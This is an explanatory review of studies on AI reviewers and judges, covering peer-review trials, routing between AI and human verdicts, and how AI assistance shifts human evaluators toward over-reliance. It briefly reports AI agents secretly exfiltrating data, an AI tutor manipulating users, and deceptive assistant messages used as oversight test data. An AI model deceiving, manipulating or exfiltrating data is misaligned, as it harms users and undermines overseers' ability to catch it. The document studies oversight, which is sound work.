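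The AI grader is harder to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other (85.8%). But the scientists rated roughly 85% of all criticisms correct, so a grader that marked every criticism correct would agree with them nearly as often.

The precision scores give a more direct reason for doubt. For the three models that the scientists had also rated, the share of fully positive criticisms was:

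| AI reviewer | Rated by scientists, % | Rated by the AI grader, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2 | 53.4 |

The benchmark leaves out a few of the 82 papers, but that can't explain a 29-point gap. The grader seems to have graded GPT-5.2 and Claude much more leniently than the scientists did, and Gemini hardly more leniently. It put the three models in the same order as the scientists did, so the benchmark may still be useful for ranking them. But a developer would be badly misled by reading GPT-5.2's precision as the share of its criticisms that an expert would endorse.

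### A conference-wide trial

AAAI, a major AI research conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting one AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the AI review system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, could run code and search the literature, and criticised its own draft before revising it. It gave no score or recommendation. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each.

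Authors and programme committee members could then rate any review, human or AI, by scoring their agreement with survey statements from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). The AI reviews scored worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

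According to the survey, AI reviews are better at finding technical errors but also contain more of their own. Both can be true because a review that makes many technical claims has more chances to be right and to be wrong. The rated criticisms of the *Nature*-family papers suggest the same pattern.

But I wouldn't put much weight on the exact differences. People chose whether to answer, and they could see from the label which reviews came from AI. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers. They also gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. This may have lowered the ratings of human reviews, since people whose work has just been criticised may be harsher raters. That can't fully explain the preference for AI reviews, though, because authors preferred them more strongly than committee members did.

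The committee members' other answers are more balanced. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Authors were split on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

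### A blind comparison with paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews blind, so that labels saying which was which couldn't influence anyone. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 papers, came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, in one version with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and in another with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

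GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. It chose the AI review in all 132 comparisons where it reached a decision, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Times Higher Education reported that the AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas on the list, from methods and theory to figures and tables.

A unanimous verdict from an AI judge is weak evidence by itself. Language models can be biased toward text written by other language models, and the grader in PeerReview Bench shows how far an AI judge's ratings of AI reviews can differ from scientists' ratings. To check for this bias, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage after the rewriting, and also among reviews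 of similar length.

The human evidence comes from three former journal editors, who didn't know that one review in each pair was by an AI model. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. If all 30 were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 69% and 96%. But the editors seem to have judged the same ten randomly chosen pairs, which would make the range wider. The result is decent evidence that editors would usually prefer the AI review, though it shows almost nothing about how that preference varies between fields or kinds of paper.

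Musgrave, an academic who reviews for international-relations journals, published a critical reply. He thinks the paper generalises too much from a small sample. He also thinks its rubric rewards reviews that list every flaw, while a good human reviewer picks out the few things that matter. The second point fits rapidPeer, which asks its reviewers to be comprehensive. It fits the ratings of the *Nature*-family papers less well, because the AI reviewers there made few criticisms and a higher share of them were important.

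His most serious objection is that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the papers. Without the paper, a judge can't easily tell an insightful criticism from a confident mistake, so the judges may have rewarded the more convincing text. King and Worthington partly answer this by checking each review's claims against the manuscript. They report that the AI reviews had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims, and no fabricated sources.

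Musgrave also writes that the paper offers no test to separate form from substance, but the rewritten human reviews are such a test. He had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the paper, and it is unclear from his post which objections came from it. If this one did, it is another case of an AI reviewer saying a paper lacks something it contains.

The result on incorrect claims seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that the top-rated human reviewers made the fewest such claims. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models they tested, and it reviewed drafts without thousands of lines of code or dozens of supplementary files. The two checks also catch different errors. GPT-5.2's complaint about the LHCb paper would pass a comparison with the manuscript, because the settings were missing. Only someone who knew the field could see that the complaint was misplaced.

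Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews for journals had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which the human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

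Planted errors make it possible to compare reviewers without asking which review people prefer. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint that repeated a 2008 experiment on three articles about medical trials. The 607 human reviewers in 2008 found 27% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and even the weakest of the 15 models found more than half. The gap exaggerates the difference in skill, because nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. These percentages also don't measure how many false criticisms came with the correct ones.

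None of these comparisons measured whether the feedback made the papers better, as King and Worthington acknowledge for their own study. The closest evidence comes from trials at two other computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML, where authors could use Google's AI review tool. Wu reports that 35.4% of theory-paper authors said the tool found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

### Can AI judges explain in detail?

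By late 2026, a strong model with time and access to the whole work can write criticisms that specialists rate as highly as those of a good human reviewer, including some that no human reviewer made, so AI judges in general are not incapable of detailed explanation. Most of the weak rationales in earlier sections came from judges that wrote a few sentences about two short answers, often with smaller models and no tools, and after training that rewarded only the verdict. A cheap judge run over thousands of answers may not give rationales as good as these detailed reviews.

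A narrower version of the claim holds, which is that AI reviewers often misjudge how much a fault matters, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it graded the students' mathematics. A reviewer with this weakness can list faults well and still be a poor guide to the verdict.

The peer-review studies also do not measure faithfulness. The AAAI system gave no score or recommendation, so it had no verdict to explain.

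The remaining errors matter less when the reader knows the paper. Authors can tolerate one wrong criticism in seven because they can usually spot it. An overseer who hasn't read the paper would struggle to tell which one is wrong, since all seven are stated with equal confidence and supported by quotations.

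## Does combining separate AI and human verdicts beat either alone?

The AI and human reviewers of the *Nature*-family papers often found different faults, so an author learns more from reading both kinds of review than from either alone. Verdicts can't be combined in the same way, because if an AI judge passes an answer and a person fails it, the final evaluation has to follow one of them.

Hybrid evaluation uses both AI and human judgements to reach a final evaluation. In its simplest form, an AI judge and human evaluators assess the same items without seeing each other's verdicts, and a rule then picks one verdict for each item. Most rules use the AI judge's verdict when its confidence is high and the human verdict when its confidence is low. Researchers call this routing. The combination achieves complementarity if it is more accurate than either the AI judge or the human evaluators alone.

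### How much could a combination gain?

A rule that picks between two verdicts only makes a difference when exactly one of them is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of items where the people are right and the AI judge is wrong the opportunity (Ω). The risk (R) is the share where the people are wrong and the AI judge is right, because using the human verdict there would spoil a correct one. A perfect rule would find the right verdict whenever either side had it, so:

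accuracy of a perfect rule = AI accuracy + Ω = human accuracy + R

largest gain over the better source = min(Ω, R)

The gain is the smaller of the two because the more accurate side makes fewer errors that the other side could correct.

Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and groups of three people answer the same 3,957 questions. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them and the people's most common answer on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. For every 1,000 questions, that means:

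| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 498 | 155 |
| Sonnet wrong | 127 | 220 |

A perfect rule would fail only on the 220 questions that both sides got wrong, so its accuracy would be 78.0%, 12.7 points higher than Sonnet's.

No real rule can come close to that, partly because some of the opportunity is luck. Suppose a coin answers yes-or-no questions alongside an AI judge that is right 65.3% of the time. The coin will be right on about half the judge's errors, so its opportunity is about 17%, more than the people's 12.7%. A rule can't use the coin's correct answers because nothing distinguishes them from its wrong ones. About half the questions in this test had only two possible answers, so the people's figure probably includes some lucky guesses too.

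Errors in the answer key can also make it seem that combining verdicts would help. Shi and colleagues reread one transcript in which an AI agent secretly sent data out. The AI judge had called the agent's behaviour suspicious, but this was scored as wrong, apparently because the answer key recorded whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded.

Combining verdicts probably offers a smaller gain in most ordinary evaluation work than in Shi and colleagues' study. They looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a combination can add little when one side is nearly perfect. They rejected a test of finding backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%. Human verdicts can improve on an AI judge's accuracy only by correcting its errors, so the gain on that test would have been at most 4.2 percentage points.

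All these figures concern verdicts, not the quality of explanations, and routing doesn't improve explanations by itself. When a rule replaces an AI verdict with a different human one, the AI judge's rationale still supports the discarded verdict, so the final verdict has no explanation unless the person also wrote down their reasons.

### A gain in fact-checking

The clearest gain comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users for factual accuracy. The AI judge split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict, repeating this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

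The human raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They could do their own research online but saw nothing from the AI judge. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI judge was right 87.7%.

Jain and colleagues then used the majority vote for every sentence on which the AI judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI verdict for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time. The table below shows where the gain came from, with accuracy in per cent. The figures for the high-confidence sentences can be calculated from the other two rows.

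| AI judge's confidence | Sentences | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4 | 82.2 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7 | 80.6 |

gain over the AI judge = share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on that share)

= (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

The combination got about 30 more sentences right than the AI judge alone. The AI judge made roughly 236 errors, so routing removed about an eighth of them.

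The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. The exact threshold doesn't seem to matter much, because the combination also beat the AI judge alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the combination reached 90.3% at the 0.62 threshold.

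### A smaller gain on varied tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much wider range of tasks, including looking up facts, understanding long stories, solving puzzles, answering graduate-level science questions and spotting AI assistants that deceive their users. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three people, again recruited from Prolific, voted on each question. Xu and colleagues used 634 of the 1,586 questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

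On the full test set, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or four more correct answers out of 952. Three of the four were on fact-lookup questions and one on a science question. On the other six datasets, the best rule did no better than GPT-5-mini.

Only the human verdict was right in 8.9% of cases (the opportunity), so a rule that always chose the correct verdict when the two differed would have reached 77.8% accuracy. Only GPT-5-mini was right in about 28% of cases (the risk). When exactly one of them was right, it was therefore GPT-5-mini about three times out of four.

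The test was too small to settle whether routing works on such tasks. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to reliably detect a gain like the one at Google DeepMind, but after setting some aside for the rules, they had only 952. They estimated that a test of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one they observed.

They also report results for the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, chosen separately within each dataset. A routing rule would normally send these questions to people, but people were right on only 35.2% of them, slightly below GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. This is the main difference from the fact-checking study, where people were almost 11 points better on the low-confidence sentences.

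On these 122 questions, three routing rules scored 36.1%, 40.2% and 41.8%, while a perfect rule would have scored 53.3%. The best of the three added five correct answers to GPT-5-mini's 46, and the worst lost two. Two of the five came from the science questions, where the correct option was always listed first, which may have helped people guess. The combination was significantly better than GPT-5-mini in a statistical test on single ratings, but not in the same kind of test on majority votes.

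The 41.8% applies to only an eighth of the test set, so routing would add about half a point overall, not four.

### The largest test

The study by Shi and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the largest of the three. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets, most of which relate to overseeing AI systems. The AI judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

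Shi and colleagues measured an AI judge's confidence in four ways, for example by asking for it or by counting how many of five answers agreed. They tried up to three routing rules. One picked whichever side was more confident, one switched to the human verdict when the AI judge's confidence fell below a threshold, and one used both sides' confidence to predict which was more likely to be right. They set the rules on training questions pooled from several datasets and tested them on 3,163 other questions.

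The researchers tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling that measure, and a pairing of an AI judge with people. For each configuration, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing because nobody could know in advance which rule that would be. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the AI judge or the people alone, whichever did better.

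In half of the configurations behind that average, the people had seen help from the AI judge before answering, so their verdicts were not independent of it. The average is also over configurations rather than questions, so a dataset with 58 test questions can count for about as much as one with 1,227.

The results for Sonnet and people who worked without help are more informative. These are the figures for six of the datasets and for all eight together, in per cent, with confidence measured by agreement among Sonnet's five answers:

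| Dataset and task | Sonnet | People | Best rule | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS: answer a factual question | 81.2 | 80.4 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| CulturalBench: mark statements about a culture true or false | 72.8 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| Liar's Bench: decide whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.6 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Attune: pick the reply that a user preferred | 53.4 | 46.1 | 53.2 | 70.4 |
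| Diff-Aware: questions about bias and fairness | 84.5 | 37.9 | 81.0 | 91.4 |
| SafeAgentBench: decide whether a robot should do a task | 78.3 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| All eight datasets | 67.0 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 79.1 |

Over all the questions, the best rule beat Sonnet by about 0.9 points. Across the three studies, routing gains between 0.4 and 1.6 points when researchers pool all the questions and pick the best rule afterwards, so the studies disagree less than their headline results suggest.

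Someone who evaluates only one kind of work should compare routing with whichever of the AI or the humans judges that work better, and the results of that comparison are much less even. On FACTS, routing was five points better than Sonnet, and most of the gains in the other two studies also came from fact-checking. On SafeAgentBench, routing was 5.4 points worse than using the human verdicts alone.

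Many of the rules made little use of the human verdicts. With Gemini, the rule that predicted which side was right always chose the AI verdict, so it missed all 418 AI errors that the human verdicts could have corrected. The threshold rule chose the human verdict on only 54 of the 3,163 questions and corrected 15 errors.

Shi and colleagues also tested several methods that estimate confidence from the internal workings of a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, or train it to predict its own errors. None consistently beat the better of the human and AI verdicts alone. They then trained a rule on records of who had been right, and it used the human verdict for 95.8% of the questions. Using Qwen's verdict for the rest gave 13 more correct answers than using the human verdict every time.

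### Confidence that doesn't find the errors

Routing by an AI judge's confidence requires that confidence to be lower when the judge is wrong. A calibrated judge, whose confidence matches its accuracy on average, may not meet this requirement. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 items and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because it is the same for errors and correct verdicts. Another judge reports 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its confidence is far too high, but a threshold of 95% would separate its errors from its correct verdicts.

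Rescaling the confidence can correct the second judge's exaggeration, but it can't help the first judge, as Xu and colleagues point out. Routing depends on how well the confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, can measure this too.

GPT-5-mini's best confidence measure predicted its accuracy with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a mixed set of 191 questions, though some of that probably came from telling hard datasets from easy ones. On 306 conversations in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving someone, every confidence measure that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, so a rule that relied on confidence would have sent conversations to people more or less at random. In the study by Shi and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the three people predicted their accuracy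 less well, with an AUROC of 0.64.

A judge that makes the same mistake every time looks certain when confidence is measured by consistency, which explains much of the poor result on SafeAgentBench. For 39 unsafe tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while all three people gave the right one. Both sides counted as fully confident, so the rule, which settled ties in favour of the AI judge, chose Sonnet's wrong answer.

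Google DeepMind's judge only fact-checked sentences, so a confidence of 0.62 probably meant much the same for each one. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, set their rules on several tasks at once. After rescaling, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.04 to 0.09 on average across all the questions, but by 0.14 to 0.18 within a single dataset. A threshold that suits the combined tasks can therefore be wrong for each individual task.

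### Shared errors and unequal skill

Even a judge that knew when it was likely to be wrong would gain nothing from people who made the same mistakes. If the errors of Sonnet and the people were unrelated, the opportunity would be the chance that the people are right times the chance that Sonnet is wrong, or 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7%. The actual figure was 12.7%, because questions that are hard for one side tend to be hard for the other. Shi and colleagues express this as:

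Ω = P(people right) × P(AI wrong) − C

where C is the amount by which shared errors exceed what chance would produce, 9.0 points in this case.

Two AI judges share more of their errors than an AI judge and people do. The correlation between whether one was right and whether the other was right was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for an AI judge and people. A perfect rule for choosing between two verdicts would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two AI judges and 79.1% with Sonnet and people, although Gemini and the people were almost equally accurate. This is a good reason to use people rather than a second AI judge to correct the first, if a rule can identify which verdicts need correcting.

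Items where the human verdict would correct the AI judge's are harder to find when the judge is much more accurate than the people. The risk minus the opportunity equals the AI judge's accuracy minus the people's, so a large gap means that most switches to the human verdict will do harm. Xu and colleagues had a gap of 19 points and almost no gain. But routing gained more at Google DeepMind, where the gap was 7.1 points, than it did with Sonnet, where the gap was 2.8 points. The people's accuracy on the low-confidence items matters more than their overall accuracy.

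The size of the gap also depends on who the people are and how many of them vote. All three studies used paid raters from Prolific, who would struggle with graduate-level science. Specialists might correct more of the AI judge's errors, but none of the studies tested that. On CulturalBench, a single person was right 60.2% of the time, and a group of three people voting was right 71.0% of the time.

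An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Skill mattered here too. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI on their own, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions, which include verdicts, than on creating content.

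These experiments used older AI systems, and in most of them people saw the AI's advice before deciding, so they are weak evidence about rules that pick between independent verdicts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examines the same experiments and argues that the average is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

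### Routing by content

The content of a question may indicate whether the person or the AI judge is right, even when their confidence doesn't. Xu and colleagues studied conversations in which an AI tutor secretly tried to manipulate a user. People caught attempts to get a researcher's email address that GPT-5-mini missed, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links that people missed. There were few such cases, but they suggest sending social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI judge.

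Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. Averaged over the eight datasets, this method scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It gained 4.6 points on Liar's Bench but lost 6.9 on CulturalBench, so patterns from one set of tasks did not carry over reliably to another.

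Each CulturalBench question comes with several proposed answers, and more than one can be true. Among the questions where Sonnet marked more than one as true and only Sonnet or only the people were right overall, the people were right in 96 cases and Sonnet in 23. Using the human verdict whenever Sonnet marked more than one answer as true would have added 73 correct answers, or about six points, roughly four times the gain from the confidence rules. But Shi and colleagues found this pattern only after comparing the verdicts with the answer key, and the rule works because 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer. Telling Sonnet that most questions have only one true answer would probably have corrected many of the same errors without human verdicts.

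## What happens when people evaluate with AI help?

In most of the routing results, people never saw the AI judge's output. At work, they often see some AI output before they decide, such as a draft critique, a suggested label, a list of sources or a full rationale. This help, called assistance, can draw a person's attention to a fault they would have missed, but it can also lead to over-reliance, in which the person accepts AI advice that is wrong. For example, a council officer who reads a fluent rationale for the speed-limit paragraph may never check whether a fall from 12 to 6 is 60 per cent.

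### Editing an AI critique

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested at OpenAI whether written critiques help people evaluate code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Each comment in its critiques is attached to a quotation from the code. In one example, the code should open files only from the folder /safedir, so it checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT's comment on this check is that a folder with a similar name would pass it. For example, the check would accept a file in /safedir-old.

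In one test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote down what they had changed. They were supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries, which made the test harder for the models. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each item. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

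For the comparison with teams, McAleese and colleagues used code in which an earlier rater had already found a natural bug. Some contractors wrote their own critiques, and others started with CriticGPT's critique already in the text box. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique then rated whether it covered all the clear and severe problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks:

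| Who wrote the critique | Covered the severe problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | least often | fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | much more often | most |
| Contractors editing CriticGPT's critique | about as often as CriticGPT | in between |

The contractors mostly kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them. Deleting comments removed some of the invented bugs. The contractors seldom added their own comments, which is probably why the teams found no more bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

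CriticGPT could also be made more selective without human help. It picks the best of 28 candidate critiques using this score, where λ sets how much a longer critique is worth:

score = predicted human rating + λ × number of quoted passages

With a lower λ, CriticGPT invents fewer bugs but also misses more real ones. The human-AI teams covered more of the real problems than a version of CriticGPT that invented as few bugs. This is the study's best evidence that people added something.

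The contractors were not the best reviewers available, and some didn't know the software libraries involved. The code was also short. Current models are much stronger than CriticGPT, so they may report fewer nonexistent bugs, which would leave people less to delete, or their mistakes may be harder to spot.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a second person read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Without critiques, a second person gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison makes CriticGPT look more helpful than it was, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. Some of the second raters may also have been persuaded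 by a bad critique.

### Advice on a finished draft

The person can also write first and have the AI comment on the draft. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the organisers could see. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It did not propose new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

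One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama. The system pointed to a table of Llama 2 results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for the system, which gave suggestions on 18,946 of them. Most of the others needed none. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 26.6% revised their review by more than a few characters, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% figure leaves out selected reviews that got no suggestions, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Counting all the selected reviews, at least 22.4% were revised, still more than twice the control group's rate.

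Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the original drafts, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across all the reviews, reviewers adopted only about one suggestion in six, by Claude's count. Reviewers probably also improve their drafts when they revise without advice, and the trial didn't compare those revisions with the ones made after advice.

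The effects were small across all the selected reviews, which grew by an average of 21 words, compared with 7 in the control group. Authors' replies to the selected reviews were 6% longer. Longer reviews and replies may make the exchange more useful, but nobody measured whether the papers improved. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

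A more specific review also doesn't always contain more of the reviewer's own thinking. One reviewer complained that a paper on image classification neglected other visual tasks. The AI system suggested two example questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The questions gave the authors something concrete to answer, but the authors would have thought the reviewer wrote them.

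The advice had little effect on verdicts. Average scores changed no more in the selected group than in the control group. The reviewers had already scored the papers, and the system was not given those scores and did not suggest any, so there was no AI verdict to copy. No group saw advice before writing, so we can't tell from the trial how much the order mattered.

### Evidence without the verdict

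Some parts of an AI judge's output are safer to show people than others. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help and a control without help, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Each form showed a different combination of the judge's web searches, quotations from sources, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The main analysis covered the 280 low-confidence sentences from the routing test, on which the judge was correct 60.5% of the time, less often than the people it was helping.

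Only one form of help significantly improved overall accuracy. People who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. The table shows individual accuracy in per cent, split by whether the AI judge's verdict was right, even where people didn't see that verdict:

| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
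|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86 | significantly worse than no help |

The figures for people without help imply an average of about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so the gain from quotations is probably four to six points.

The full rationale helped most when the AI judge was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. If the two effects cancelled out, the 15-point gain on the judge's correct verdicts would mean a loss of more than 20 points on its wrong ones. People still relied too much on the AI, even though the interface warned them in several places that the output could be misleading.

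The clearest harm came from showing a verdict with support, either the reasoning and quotations or a confidence score. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy when the judge was wrong, but not significantly. The groups were too small to show that either is safe. People may be readier to question a bare "inaccurate" than one backed by an argument or a percentage.

Quotations leave the person to decide whether the sentence is true. They can help even when the AI judge drew the wrong conclusion from them, as long as it found the right sources. Search results alone made almost no difference. A "debate" that showed two full rationales for opposite verdicts also made almost no difference, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other form of help and people stopped reading.

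The evidence for quotations (p = 0.023) is weaker than it looks because nine forms were tested. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would still occur nearly one time in five. Jain and colleagues then ran a larger round in which everyone saw the search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing with these votes reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% using the original votes from people without help.

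But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may account for some of those two points. In a still later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing reached 90.3% without assistance. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full rationale with a confidence score made people less accurate overall. Quotations may therefore be most useful to beginners, and help that worked in a pilot may need retesting a few months later.

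### Fewer corrections of the AI's mistakes

People's overall accuracy doesn't show how often they correct the AI judge's errors. Write a for the judge's accuracy, q₁ for the people's accuracy where the judge is right, and q₀ for their accuracy where it is wrong. Then:

people's accuracy = a · q₁ + (1 − a) · q₀

Assistance can raise q₁ and lower q₀ while the total stays about the same. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in their October 2026 study. In one form of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. People saw them in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. For every 1,000 questions, the numbers that people got right were approximately:

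| | Without help | With Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| All | 625 | 617 |

On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they were shown the candidates. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only that would probably miss the harm. The candidates also reduced the accuracy that routing could achieve. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's verdicts and people's would get about 72% right using the assisted verdicts, compared with 78% using the unassisted ones.

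In the other form of help, Gemini 3 Flash Preview split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On CulturalBench, the test of cultural knowledge, Gemini answered all the smaller questions itself in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

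These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Only 11 people worked without help on SafeAgentBench, the robot-safety test. Also, "wrong" describes a separate answer from the same model, not the advice people saw. On the fact-lookup questions, the model could search the web when giving that separate answer but not when helping people. This difference may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on those questions among people who saw Sonnet's candidates.

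Shi and colleagues also corrected two data-handling problems that could have changed the result. An early version of the analysis included older answers from people without help, which gave that group about seven votes per question on the fact-lookup dataset instead of three and made it look better than the assisted groups. On CulturalBench, the software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their format, which made assistance look better than it was. The remaining pattern is fairly convincing because it appears with both forms of help and agrees with the fact-checking experiment, where the groups worked at the same time.

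People often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right. Among people who picked a candidate from the list, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about which reply a user preferred. Picking at random would have worked better. People couldn't see the ranking, but Sonnet may have written a more persuasive rationale for its top candidate. Some of these questions may also mislead people and models in the same way.

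For safety work, the type of error also matters. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed dangerous plans for a robot without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates, and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help. If the assistance caused these differences, it made people more willing to approve plans, including dangerous ones.

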